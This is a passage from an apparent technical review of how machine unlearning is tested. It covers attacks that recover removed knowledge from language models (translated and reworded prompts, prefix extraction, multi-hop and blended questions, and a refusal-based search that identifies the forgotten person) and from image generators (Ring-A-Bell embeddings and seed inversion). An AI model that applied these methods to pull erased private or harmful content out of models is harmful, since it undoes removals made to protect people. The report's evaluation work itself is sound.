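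His parents' jobs make a better test because nothing in his name suggests them. His father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When Gupta and colleagues asked the SimNPO model about the jobs, again with an authority prompt, its answer was an architect and a journalist. The judge scored this wrong answer 0.739, well above the threshold. This was one of three disagreements between the judge and a human reader in an audit of ten responses.

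Guessing cannot explain every answer, however. The AltPO model correctly answered that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, and the NPO model reproduced, word for word, a 27-word sentence about how the professions of Abilov's parents had shaped his writing. The answers could also have come from the prompts, because the model that writes them in Rybak and colleagues' loop can see the hidden answer. But none of the ten prompts in the audit gives the answer away, so at least some of the target probably survived unlearning.

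Gupta and colleagues would have had to attack a retain-only model to find out how much, and they did not. They also never define the "unprotected base model". Elsewhere they use "base language model" for Llama before it was trained on TOFU. If they mean the same here, a model that had never been trained on the two authors scored 87.5%, more than any of the unlearned models, and the attack does not measure what those models remember. More likely they mean the TOFU-trained model before unlearning, which would make 87.5% the original model's rate.

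Even on that reading, the result depends heavily on the missing control. Take SimNPO's 74.7% and two invented rates for a retain-only model:

- If the retain-only model scored 70%, normalised recovery would be (74.7 − 70) / (87.5 − 70), or about 27%.
- If it scored 10%, normalised recovery would be (74.7 − 10) / (87.5 − 10), or about 83%.

In the first case, unlearning removed most of what the attack can measure. In the second, it removed very little.

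Other studies give a rough idea of the true rate. Kim and colleagues' retain-only model had a leakage rate of 23.75% on questions that named the author, even though the judge had instructions to ignore anything guessable. For example, the model correctly answered that none of one author's books had become a film, and that a writer of religious romances had also tried historical fiction. Gupta and colleagues' judge was more lenient, so their rate would probably be higher.

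ROUGE-L recall measures how much of a reference answer's wording a response reproduces in the same order. Maini and colleagues found that two models scored 0.36 and 0.44 on TOFU before any training on it. Gupta and colleagues' judge scores had a correlation of 0.924 with ROUGE-L, so a judge with a threshold of 0.2 might credit many answers from a model never trained on TOFU.

One of their results is evidence against guessing as the main explanation. If easy questions explained the success rates, the same questions should score highly for every unlearned model. But across 320 matched pairs of suite and question, the correlations between methods ranged only from −0.02 to 0.29. Errors by the judge could also keep these correlations low, so a retain-only model would still be the most direct check.

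Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, propose a correction that needs no second model. They start from Exact Memorization, the share of answer tokens that a model predicts correctly. In their simplified example, the original model predicts all nine tokens of an answer about the florist and the game developer. After unlearning with their own method, the model misses only "florist", "game" and "developer". It still scores 6/9, or 0.67, although it no longer predicts any of the facts in the answer.

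From the score they subtract a baseline for guessing,

Σ P(the model predicts *v*) × P(the next token is *v*),

summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary. This is how often the model's prediction would match a token drawn at random from the forget set. The correction allows for common words such as "was" and "a", but the baseline on TOFU is only about 0.01. It also does nothing about Kuwait City, because that guess depends on the name in the question and not on how common the word is. A retain-only model would see the same name and could make the same guess, which is why it remains the better control.

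### Translated questions

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, without any adversarial framing. They translated each translation back to check its meaning and rejected one of the 280. Of the 1,116 responses from the four unlearned models, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, 2.5% to 5% in French, 2.5% in Chinese and zero in the other three languages.

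The 2.95% leak rate for translation does not show that translation is a weak attack, because the test may have missed leaks. For this test they dropped the judge and counted a leak whenever ROUGE-L exceeded 0.3, a threshold they had not checked against human judgement. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic or Hindi would share almost no words with them. The paper also reports no rate for the original model, so 2.95% could be close to the most this test can detect.

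The measure can also give credit to a wrong answer. The reference answer to one question is "Author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is male." A German reply that wrongly called him a woman would still share three of the six words, because it would repeat his name. The German rate was exactly 10% for all four methods, and the Spanish rate was exactly 5%. This agreement suggests that the leaks depended more on the questions and the scoring than on what each method had left behind. A better test would use a judge that understands the language of the reply, and would ask the original and retain-only models the same translated questions.

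### Removals that held

Rewording does not always bring the target back. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight methods on multiple-choice biosecurity questions. They turned the questions into conversations and poems, translated them, removed or replaced technical terms, and added irrelevant text before them. None of these changes significantly affected the accuracy of models unlearned with RMU or with two other methods that largely preserved general ability. Four other methods resisted too, but their models had become worse at other subjects, which may be part of the reason.

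The exception was ELM, short for Erasure of Language Memory. It had cut accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%, but adding irrelevant text in another language brought it back to 57.3%. Jang and colleagues also trained decoders on the models' hidden representations. Adding the same text made the answers readable in the ELM model, but the decoders recovered nothing meaningful from the RMU model. Most of the other rewordings had much less effect on ELM, so a tester who left out irrelevant text in another language could have missed most of the weakness.

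The RMU model's low overall score partly reflects a failure to answer in the required form. Only about 40% of its responses were a valid option letter, and Jang and colleagues scored the rest at 25%, the rate expected by chance. The valid responses were right about 40% of the time.

RMU's resistance here seems to conflict with its failure when Kim and colleagues left out the authors' names. The breadth of the forget set may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues trained RMU on questions built around particular names, whereas the usual biosecurity version trains on text from a whole field, which gives the model no single name to react to. This explanation is a guess, because neither study varied breadth on its own.

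*OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) also tested removal with a broad forget set, and its forgetting score stayed high under nine types of adversarial prompt. Choi and colleagues wrote 15,651 questions from the Wikipedia pages of 20 well-known people and had models forget one person at a time. Their method combines NPO with training on retained material and a penalty for moving the weights too far. They had no retain-only model to compare with, so they combined answer probability, ROUGE-L and the Truth Ratio into a single score. They also warn that their method can leave a model producing gibberish, which would score well on the first two measures even if the knowledge remained.

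## Partial inputs: fragments, completions and finding out what was removed

The fingerprint reader on a phone is usually too small to capture a whole fingertip. Guan, Feng and Zhou note in *Toward the Whole Picture* (2026) that small sensors are becoming the default on mobile devices. Phones therefore store several partial prints and unlock when a new touch matches any one of them. NYU Tandon's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?* describes how researchers there and at Michigan State University measured how much this helps an impostor. They looked for "MasterPrints", which they defined as prints that match at least 4% of the others in a batch. They found an average of 92 in batches of 800 partial prints, but only one in a batch of 800 full prints. In simulations, artificial partial prints matched between 26% and 65% of users within five attempts, and the rate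 rose with the number of partial prints stored for each user.

The opening words of a removed text may be enough to make an unlearned model reproduce the rest. But a model that was never trained on the text may also complete it if the rest is easy to guess, so a correct completion may not show that the unlearned model retained the text.

### Extraction strength

In a prefix test, the tester supplies the beginning of an unlearned text and checks whether the model produces the rest. Repeating the test with longer beginnings shows how much of the text the model must be given before it can do so. Completion tests can also leave a gap elsewhere in a text, as Gupta and colleagues did in their encyclopedia prompts.

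Wang and colleagues recommend a measure called **extraction strength**. Take a question whose reference answer has *n* tokens, and let the model choose its most probable token at every step. If *k* is the smallest number of answer tokens the tester has to supply before the model writes all the others correctly, then

extraction strength = 1 − *k*/*n*.

The score is 1 if the question alone brings back the whole answer, and 0 if the model gets even the last token wrong.

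Suppose the forget set contains the question "What is the first book by the novelist born in Lisbon about?" and the answer "Her first novel follows a lighthouse keeper who collects clocks". Counting each word as one token, *n* is 10. The original model replies to the question with the whole sentence, so it scores 1. The other two models respond as follows.

| Words supplied | Unlearned model continues | Retain-only model continues |
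|---|---|---|
| None | "Her first novel follows a young sailor" | "Her first novel is a love story" |
| 5, up to "a" | "young sailor" | "young woman" |
| 6, up to "lighthouse" | "keeper who collects clocks" | "keeper who finds a letter" |
| 9, up to "collects" | "clocks" | "stamps" |

The unlearned model needs six words, so it scores 1 − 6/10, or 0.4. The retain-only model never produces "clocks" and scores 0. A tester can average these scores over the forget set and use the averages in place of the three recovery rates in the formula for normalised recovery.

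If a fragment gets the model to complete the text correctly, a longer fragment will too, because the model would have written the extra words itself. The score therefore depends only on the position of the last word the model gets wrong. On Exact Memorization, which counts every correctly predicted token, the unlearned model scores 0.9 because it misses only "lighthouse". But the retain-only model still scores 0.6, for predicting words such as "novel" and "who".

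Extraction strength can still mislead in both directions:

- If the reference answer is "Lisbon is the city where she was born", a model that knows nothing about the novelist may be able to finish the sentence after four words. It would score 0.5, although the tester supplied the only fact. Running the retain-only model exposes this, and the tester can avoid it by writing answers that put the fact near the end.
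- A model that replies "It's about a man who keeps a lighthouse and hoards clocks" has revealed the plot, but it scores 0 unless it can also finish the reference sentence word for word. Low scores need a check by a judge that looks at meaning.

Extraction strength has done well in comparisons with other measures. Wang and colleagues looked for a measure whose scores before a disturbance, such as fine-tuning, correlated with its scores afterwards, and extraction strength did best overall. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which drew on a collection of more than 450 models, also ranks it as the most reliable. In the tests that Lee and colleagues also applied to the Truth Ratio, extraction strength had a combined score of 0.875 and Exact Memorization 0.782, but their own measure, based on hidden representations, came first.

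### Fragments of songs and books

For a longer text, testers can move a window along it and try to recover each passage from the words before it. They can multiply the probabilities the model gives to each successive token in the passage to get the chance that it would write the exact passage in one attempt. Checking only the model's most probable continuation would miss passages that it produces some of the time.

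*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) applies this to windows of 200 characters, with the first 100 as the prompt. A passage counts as extractable if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of writing the next 100 characters exactly. Before unlearning, the extraction rate for the works in the forget pool was 8.27% for a 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model and 7.20% for the 7-billion-weight version. Choruses often passed the threshold, while verses often fell short.

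With rates this low, the original model will fail on most fragments that a tester picks at random, so the unlearned model's failures on them will provide little evidence of unlearning. The tester should first find fragments that the original model can complete, and report results for those separately.

Longer fragments usually recover more. But according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), lengthening the prompt does not let a tester extract just any passage, because more text comes back only if the model had memorised more. Repetitive texts are an exception. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* includes "Drive", a 2025 song by The Weeknd released after two of the tested models were trained. Both models still gave a high probability to passages that nearly repeated the prompt. An unlearned model could do the same with a chorus it had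 completely lost, so testers should remove fragments that already contain their continuation or compare the results with a retain-only model.

### Searching for an unknown target

All these tests require the tester to have the forgotten text. An outsider often won't know what a developer removed, and that information can itself be sensitive. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant answers questions about other patients normally but declines to answer one about this patient, the refusal reveals the link.

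Au and colleagues tested whether an attacker could find such a target using only the text of a model's replies. The attacker had retained questions, which the developer did not remove, but had neither the forget set nor the original model. Au and colleagues collected the names in the retained questions and turned the questions into templates with a blank for the name. They then looked for combinations of name and template that the model refused unusually often.

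A single refusal is weak evidence, because models also refuse questions for unrelated reasons. The search therefore keeps a running estimate of how suspicious each name is and how informative each template is. A refusal makes the name more suspicious, an ordinary answer makes it less so, and a template that draws refusals for every name gets less weight. The search first spreads questions widely, then concentrates on the most suspicious names. Next, it tests the leading candidates with the same questions, so that a name isn't chosen merely because it was tested more often. Finally, it inserts the chosen name into every template and keeps the questions the model refuses.

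Au and colleagues applied the search to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, each unlearned by NPO and by two other methods:

- **DPO**, the training on pairs of answers from which NPO developed, here teaches the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer.
- **LUNAR** moves the model's hidden representations of forget-set questions towards those of questions that it genuinely cannot answer.

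They used three synthetic datasets, TOFU, DUSK and PISTOL. DUSK tests unlearning when the forget set and retain set share some knowledge. PISTOL contains relations between pairs of invented companies, with names such as Wnzatj SAS, and the direction of each relation matters. For each dataset, they had the models forget some of the information about one person or one pair of companies.

### What the search recovered

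The search identified the forgotten person or pair in all of these runs. The table also gives its recall, the share of forgotten questions it found, and its precision, the share of its reconstructed questions that belonged to the forget set.

| Dataset | Candidates | Queries used | Possible queries | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 71 names | 500 | 1,278 | 0.861 | 0.680 |
| PISTOL | 552 ordered pairs | 1,000 | 18,216 | 0.954 | 0.658 |
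| TOFU | 223 names | 5,000 | 804,138 | 0.873 | 0.576 |

Asking every possible question did not always work better than Au and colleagues' search. On PISTOL, this exhaustive search put the right pair first in only 88.9% of runs. A model that had unlearned the relation between two companies would often also refuse questions about one of them and a third company, so several pairs looked equally likely to be the one removed. Their search separated these pairs by returning to the leading candidates.

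The saving on TOFU is smaller than it appears from the table. The figure of 804,138 is 223 names multiplied by 3,606 templates, many of which ask the same thing in different words. Au and colleagues rewrote these as 74 general questions and kept the 30 with short factual answers. Asking all 30 about every name would take 6,690 queries, so 5,000 is about three-quarters of the reduced space. When they searched the original templates instead, they still found the author in 87.5% of runs, the same rate as a standard search rule used for comparison. Stopping once one name was clearly ahead took 2,488 queries on TOFU and still gave the right name every time.

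The reconstructed questions were scored by a lenient judge, which accepted any question about the same person and topic as a forgotten one. A question asking for someone's birth date could therefore match one about whether their birth details were documented. This makes the recall figures closer to the share of forgotten topics recovered than the share of exact questions. Anyone who knew the name and guessed the usual topics (birth, family, awards) would also score well on recall. Precision better shows how much the refusals add, and on TOFU more than four in ten of the reconstructed questions were wrong.

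Averaged over the three datasets, recall was 0.966 and precision 0.586 for DPO, and recall was 0.943 and precision 0.530 for NPO. LUNAR had lower recall (0.780) but higher precision (0.799), because its refusals were more confined to the forgotten questions.

How well a method hid the answers did not predict how well it hid the questions. On PISTOL, the NPO models' replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, but the search reconstructed 96.1% of the forgotten questions. The lack of shared words does not show that the models had lost the answers, since they still gave them an average probability of 0.507. A refusal is not evidence that the knowledge remains, because a model can refuse a question it could not have answered. Revealing what was removed is a separate failure from reproducing the answers, although it would also tell an attacker which name to use in rewordings and prefix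 tests.

### What the attacker needs

The search can only find names on its list. Au and colleagues assume that the forgotten person also appears in the retained questions. They reason that people have both public and private information, and that unlearning usually removes only the private part. If a developer removed every question about someone, that person's name might not be on the list. An attacker could add names from a newspaper or a staff directory, but Au and colleagues leave searches that use outside knowledge to future work.

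The perfect identification rate is also based on very few targets. In TOFU, every single-target run used the same author, Jaime Vasquez, and the other two datasets had one target each. The results are consistent across models and methods, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how much difficulty varies between targets. All the data are synthetic, and questions built from fixed patterns are easier to turn into templates than the questions people ask about a real person.

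With two forgotten people, the search still ranked both above everyone else in every run, but it did not reliably return the right number of names. For one pair in TOFU, it returned exactly two names in only four of nine runs, and recall of the forgotten questions fell to 0.590.

The attack also needs a visible change in the replies. The methods in these experiments either taught models to express ignorance or, in NPO's case, unintentionally produced enough refusals to reveal the target. A method that led the model to give an ordinary wrong answer would provide much less evidence for this search to use.

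### Hiding the trace

Au and colleagues say that varying the wording of refusals would probably not be enough, because their search compares meanings as well as words and accumulates evidence over many queries. Refusing a wider range of questions makes the model less useful and may still leave a detectable edge around the forgotten region. They propose that an outsider should not be able to tell from the replies whether a question lies inside that region.

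A retain-only model asked where the novelist was born might guess Porto or reply that it doesn't know, as it would for any writer whose birthplace was missing from its training data. An unlearned model that replied in the same way would give an outsider nothing unusual to find. Au and colleagues' most difficult case is consistent with this. When they searched TOFU without rewriting the templates, the failures came mainly from a Gemma model unlearned with LUNAR, which refused questions about the forgotten author in the same way as questions about unknown people.

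Plausible answers also seem to help hide what was removed. In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues had a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model unlearn a single question and answer. They showed GPT-4 the model's replies to five questions and asked which question had been unlearned. GPT-4 chose correctly 22.5% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, because the model still gave plausible replies to all five. GPT-4 saw only one reply to each question and could not ask for more, so this result is not directly comparable with that of Au and colleagues' attack.

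Someone with the model's weights could still identify the forgotten question, even though the model gave plausible replies. Mou and colleagues had unlearned the question by training a small set of added weights. For each candidate question, they measured how strongly further training would change the added weights compared with the rest of the model. This identified the forgotten question in 99% of cases, and in 98% when there were 1,000 candidates. A simpler version that did not compare the two sets of weights was right 40.5% of the time with five candidates.

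Mou and colleagues suggest training models on plausible alternatives instead of trying to remove facts. AltPO already does something like this by training on invented false answers. The drawback is that users will get confident falsehoods about a real person. Au and colleagues did not test AltPO, so it is unclear how well it would withstand repeated questioning. If a model named Porto in one reply and Genoa in the next, the inconsistency might reveal that something had been removed, unless the model was equally inconsistent about people who were never in its training data.

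Testers can check whether unlearning left a trace by running the same search on the unlearned model and on a retain-only model, which was trained without the removed data. If the target ranks first on the unlearned model but in the middle on the retain-only model, unlearning created the trace. If it ranks first on both, the gap in the training data is noticeable by itself, and making the unlearned model match the retain-only model would not hide it.

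TOFU's Forget Quality cannot replace this check. Its calculation doesn't take into account what the model writes, so a model could pass while refusing every question about the target. A pass also applies only to the questions in the test. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) had a Llama 3 model unlearn TOFU authors in English and then tested it on translations. With a pass mark of 0.1, the model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed when the Hindi was in its own script.

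Outsiders may be able to tell that a model has undergone unlearning even when they don't know what was removed. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026), a simple classifier recognised unlearned models from their outputs with over 90% accuracy, even on prompts unrelated to the removed material. Larger unlearned models were easier to recognise.

Full retraining removes the traces that unlearning methods leave, but it cannot hide the removal from someone who still has the old model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attacker who can obtain token probabilities from both the original model and one retrained without the forget set. In most settings, the attacker recovered at least 40% more of the removed texts word for word by using both models than by using the original alone, and in some settings twice as many. Anyone who downloaded the original weights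 before the developer replaced them could try this.

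## Blended inputs: mixing the target with related material

In most European countries, passport applicants bring their own printed photograph. Two people who look somewhat alike can exploit this by merging their faces into one picture, called a morph. If the passport office accepts it, both may later get through an automated border gate on the same passport. Ferrara, Franco and colleagues (2022), in *Morphing Attack Potential*, date the first such attack to 2014, and Scherhag, Nautsch and colleagues (2017) mention that morphing had recently been shown to work for fingerprints too.

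A prompt can also mix the target with material the model should retain. If unlearning has only trained the model to recognise the target, the model may miss it in the mixture, or it may refuse the whole mixture, including the part it should answer. The analogy with morphing is loose. Busch lists morphing as an attack on enrolment, because the altered picture is in the passport and the person at the gate shows their own face, whereas a blended prompt is presented directly to the model. Only the idea of mixing and the way of counting successes carry over.

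### How morphing studies count success

A morph succeeds only if it matches both people. But a gate may take several pictures of each traveller, and different gates use different software. One older measure, the mated morph presentation match rate, usually counts a morph as successful if each person matches it at least once. A stricter version requires every picture of both people to match.

Ferrara and colleagues' Morphing Attack Potential covers the whole range between these two. It is a grid where the entry in row *r*, column *c* is the share of morphs that both people match in at least *r* pictures on at least *c* systems. They tested 5,748 morphs, made from photographs of 150 people, on four public face recognition systems with ten gate pictures per person. Three of the ten rows show the pattern.

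| Pictures matched, at least | 1 system | 2 systems | 3 systems | 4 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.6% | 16.8% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 23.4% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Their formula doesn't require the same systems to accept both people, so a morph can count in the first column even if no single system would accept both.

The proportions of the mixture strongly affect the result. The blending factor α is the share of one face in the morph. With α at 0.5, 53.5% of morphs passed the easiest test in the grid, compared with 25.8% at 0.3. These rates are probably too low, because three of the four systems rejected between 27% and 32% of genuine matches. Similarly, an unlearned model that has lost much of its general ability would look resistant because it fails at many tasks, including ones unrelated to what was removed.

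The measure is now part of an international standard, ISO/IEC 20059, *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025). The standard covers face, iris and finger images and defines morphing attack potential as the capability of a class of attacks to deceive one or more systems. According to its introduction, such an evaluation is not a security evaluation.

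Someone testing unlearning could fill in a similar grid, with repeated attempts as rows and models unlearned by different methods as columns. The grid would show whether a kind of prompt defeats only one method or all of them. This adaptation is the report's own proposal, and the standard does not mention language models.

### Reaching the target through retained facts

A question can depend on the target without asking for it. Answering "Which river runs through the city where the novelist was born?" requires knowing the novelist's birthplace, but the answer is the Tagus. Researchers call such questions multi-hop because the model has to connect two or more facts. *Breaking Chains* (2024) reported that existing unlearning methods often removed a direct fact but failed on multi-hop questions that relied on it.

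Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, compared six kinds of multi-hop question on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights, applying six unlearning methods to each. The most familiar kind is a chain. To test whether a model had forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they asked on which continent he held citizenship. Another kind requires ruling out all but one of several candidates, and a third requires reasoning backwards from a consequence that did not happen. The other three use an alias, a general rule or a property that several things share.

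Their score is 1 − *u*/*o*, where *u* and *o* are the accuracies of the unlearned and original models. They call it Forget Quality, but it is unrelated to TOFU's measure of the same name. A score of 100% means the unlearned model got nothing right, and 0% means it did as well as the original. The table gives some of their results for the 8-billion-weight Llama model. The task-vector method measures how training on the target changes the weights, then subtracts that change from them.

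| Method | Direct question | Chain | Elimination | Backward reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0% | 82.8% | 33.3% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 71.9% | 60.6% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| Task vector | 59.0% | 63.5% | 34.9% | 27.6% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 33.0% | 81.3% | 10.6% |

Chains were not reliably better than direct questions at getting round unlearning, scoring lower in only 10 of the 18 combinations of model and method. But in 17 of the 18, at least one of the six kinds scored lower than the direct question, and in the other there was a tie. Taking the lowest of six noisy scores makes this result more likely by chance, though chance is unlikely to explain gaps as large as NPO's. A tester who used only chains would have missed the weakness in 7 of those 17 combinations.

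The score doesn't account for guessing. If the original model gets 90% of a set right and a retain-only model gets 30%, a perfectly unlearned model scores 1 − 30/90, or 67%. Elimination questions may be especially easy to guess because they narrow down the candidates. One unlearning method raised the Llama model's accuracy on three kinds of question, by 16%, 44% and 55% of its original level. Unlearning is very unlikely to have taught the model those facts, so accuracy on these questions must also depend on something else.

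Qian and colleagues also repeated questions that the unlearned models had failed, this time sampling each word in proportion to its probability instead of always choosing the most probable one. Multi-hop questions then had higher recovery rates than direct ones in 14 of the 18 combinations. For the Llama model unlearned by gradient ascent, the rates were 56.3% for multi-hop questions and 42.4% for direct ones. They conclude that unlearning mainly blocks direct recall and leaves related knowledge intact. That may be right, but a model choosing at random will name the right continent more often than the right country, because there are far fewer continents.

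Failure on multi-hop questions can also be misleading. One of the six methods halved the Llama model's score on a general reasoning test. A model whose reasoning is this impaired may fail a multi-hop question because it can no longer connect two facts, even if it still has both.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has removed the novelist's birthplace, Lisbon, and kept everything about a fictional poet born in Porto. The tester writes 100 versions of each question below and runs them on three models. The rates are invented, and *R* is normalised recovery.

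| Question | Correct answer | Original | Retain-only | Unlearned | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the novelist born? | Lisbon | 95% | 5% | 6% | 0.01 |
| Which river runs through the city where she was born? | The Tagus | 85% | 10% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Was she born further north than the poet? | No | 90% | 50% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Where were the novelist and the poet born? | Lisbon (and Porto) | 92% | 7% | 24% | 0.20 |

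The answers to the direct question suggest that the removal worked. The comparison question has the highest raw rate of correct answers, but a model that knows nothing about the novelist gets half of such comparisons right. The answers to the river question are the strongest evidence that some of the removed knowledge remains.

For each failure, the tester should check the retained half of the question. If the unlearned model no longer knows which river runs through Lisbon, its failure on the second question doesn't show whether it still knows the birthplace. The tester should also check successes, because a model can answer correctly without knowing that the birthplace is Lisbon. "The Tagus" also fits Toledo, and "no" fits every city south of Porto.

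Several comparisons together can reveal much more than one. If the model also places the novelist south of a poet from Coimbra and north of one from Setúbal, an attacker has ruled out most of the country without seeing the word "Lisbon". A tester should therefore score such answers as a set. There is little published evidence on this, and Qian and colleagues' six kinds of question do not include comparisons with a retained person.

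### Asking about two people at once

The last question in the example combines a forgotten subject with a retained one. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, tried this with TOFU. In one prompt, they asked the models to name an author born in Astana on a certain date (Nikolai Abilov, whom the models were meant to forget) and another born in Accra (Adwoa Ampomah, whom they were meant to remember).

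A retrained model named Ampomah correctly and gave a vague, wrong answer about Abilov, which is the goal of unlearning. A model trained to prefer refusals replied "I'm not sure I can help with that" and answered neither question. ECO, the filter that corrupts sensitive prompts, let the prompt through, and the model named both authors. This one example does not prove that the pairing caused the leak, because the question about Abilov leaves out his name, and Kim and colleagues found that ECO also leaked on single questions without names.

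Thaker and colleagues measured only the retained half of the replies over the whole 10% split. Pairing clearly worsened those answers for the refusal-trained model and for ECO, while answers under gradient ascent were steadier but generally poorer.

In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) extended the test to four benchmarks. They used ROUGE-L recall to compare each unlearned model's reply with the original model's answer to the retained question. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter by gradient ascent, the score fell from 0.31 on the retained question alone to 0.14 when they put a Harry Potter question before it. On a benchmark about famous people, it fell from 0.25 to 0.09.

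Some of that drop may not come from unlearning. A model answering two questions in one reply is likely to say less about each, and Hu and colleagues give no corresponding score for the original model. They also chose not to score the forgotten half, so their figures measure damage to retained answers, not recovery of the target. They acknowledge that their prompts are simple concatenations and that less obvious mixtures are untested.

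A single word can affect how an unlearned model answers a question about knowledge it was meant to retain. Thaker and colleagues took general-knowledge questions with four options and replaced one wrong option with a term common in the biosecurity forget set. The original model did slightly better on the altered questions, but the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell by 28%. Hu and colleagues repeated this with a longer list of terms. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while accuracy for gradient ascent and NPO changed by less than two points. RMU seems to react to the target's vocabulary even where the target is irrelevant, much as it reacted to authors' names.

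Recovery figures for mixed prompts exist only as part of a larger total. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) used nine kinds of probe, including questions that combine a forgotten and a retained person. Their method finds a direction in the hidden representations that goes with a person, weakens it, and trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the effect. Across all nine kinds, the probes recovered the person 63.89% of the time from the original Llama model and 20.15% after unlearning. With the four other methods they tested, the rate ranged from 54.41% to 74.63%. They list translated prompts, longer conversations and insistent instructions, but not mixed questions, as the probes that still worked best against their method.

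### Changing the proportions

None of these experiments varies the target's share of the prompt the way morphing studies vary α. There is almost no evidence on graded mixtures for language models.

A simple version would describe a writer with four details and ask for the writer's birthplace. In the first prompt, all four details would come from a poet the model was meant to retain. Each later prompt would replace one more with a detail about the novelist it was meant to forget, until all four were hers. If the model switched abruptly from answering to refusing, while a model trained only on the retained data changed gradually, that would suggest a learned boundary around the novelist. The tester would need to vary the order in which the details change, because one detail may identify the novelist by itself while the other three fit hundreds of writers.

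### Adding a style to an image prompt

With image generators, mixing is easier to control because a prompt's embedding can be added to or subtracted from. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, use this to bring back an erased concept. Take Van Gogh's style as the example. The tester writes *N* pairs of prompts that differ only in the style, such as "a harbour at dusk in the style of Van Gogh" and "a harbour at dusk". If *f* is the text encoder, the average difference between the paired embeddings gives a direction for the style:

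*ĉ* = (1/*N*) Σ [*f*(prompt with the style) − *f*(prompt without it)].

Averaging over many scenes cancels out the harbours. The tester then adds the direction to an unrelated prompt, such as "a bowl of oranges":

blended embedding = *f*("a bowl of oranges") + *ηĉ*.

The number *η* sets how much of the style goes into the blend. A search then finds a sequence of tokens that the attacker can type and whose embedding is as close as possible to the blend. These steps need only a text encoder, so the attacker can prepare the prompts without access to the edited generator.

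*η* is the nearest counterpart to α, although it only adds to the original prompt and removes nothing. Hsu and colleagues mention Van Gogh's style as a possible target, but their main experiments used nudity and violence. For violence, raising *η* from 4 to 5 increased the success rate against Gandikota and colleagues' erasure method from 50.4% to 59.2%, but the rate fell to 54.0% at 5.5. With 250 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the drop may be noise.

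Ring-A-Bell raised the success rate on violence from 42.4% to 54.0% for the edited generator, but from 60.4% to 96.4% for the unedited one. As a share of the unedited generator's rate, the edited generator's rate fell from 70% to 56% on violence and rose from 24% to 38% on nudity. Some of the attack's success comes from prompts that push any generator harder towards the concept, and testers can see how much only by comparing the two generators. For a painter's style, they would also need a generator that had never seen his work, because a prompt describing thick, swirling brushstrokes might get a fair imitation from that one too.

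### Finding the noise behind an erased picture

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image, so an attacker could choose the noise instead of changing the prompt. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) start with an existing picture of the erased concept, such as a Van Gogh painting, and run the edited model backwards to find the starting noise (the seed) that would produce it. They then run the model forwards from that seed and compare the result with the original picture.

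They tested nine erasure methods on six concepts: Van Gogh's style, nudity, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). In every case, they found seeds from which the edited generators closely reproduced the pictures. They could also reach the same picture from at least ten widely separated seeds.

The obvious objection is that some seed may exist for any picture at all. In this generator a seed consists of 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed image it turns into, so there is room for the seed to carry the whole picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues respond by measuring how likely each seed is. Generators start from noise in which every number comes from a standard normal distribution, so a seed *z* with *d* numbers has a negative log-likelihood of

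½‖*z*‖² + (*d*/2) log 2π,

where a higher value means a less likely seed. If the generator had really lost the concept, they argue, its pictures should need much less likely seeds than ordinary photographs do. They divide the distance between the erased pictures' values and those of random noise by the same distance for ordinary photographs. A ratio near 1 means that the erased pictures are no harder to reach than the photographs. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes, and many were close to those of the unedited generator.

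This answers only part of the objection. The formula depends only on the length of *z*, so a seed can count as likely even if its pattern encodes a picture. The seeds are also unlikely in the everyday sense. In one of their examples, random noise averages about 23,300 with a standard deviation of 91, while the seeds for erased pictures average 24,400 and those for ordinary photographs 24,900. Both averages are more than ten standard deviations above the average for random noise, so a user would almost never get such seeds by chance.

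Rusanovsky and colleagues ran one test of whether inversion can reproduce any image at all. They cut a picture of a church into small tiles, shuffled them and searched for a seed that would reproduce the shuffled image. The seed they found was less likely than the original picture's, and the reproduction was poor. But when they put the reproduction's tiles back in order, its score on a standard measure of how well an image fits the word "church" had fallen by only about 10%. The generator had partly reproduced an arrangement it is very unlikely to have learned.

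The method also needs the model's weights and a copy of the picture, so it mainly tests the claim that the material was removed. Ordinary photographs are the wrong comparison for that claim, because they show things that were not removed from the generator. A better comparison would be a set of paintings in an invented style, made after the generator was trained. If their seeds were as likely as those for the Van Goghs, the result would reflect the power of inversion rather than any trace of Van Gogh left in the model.

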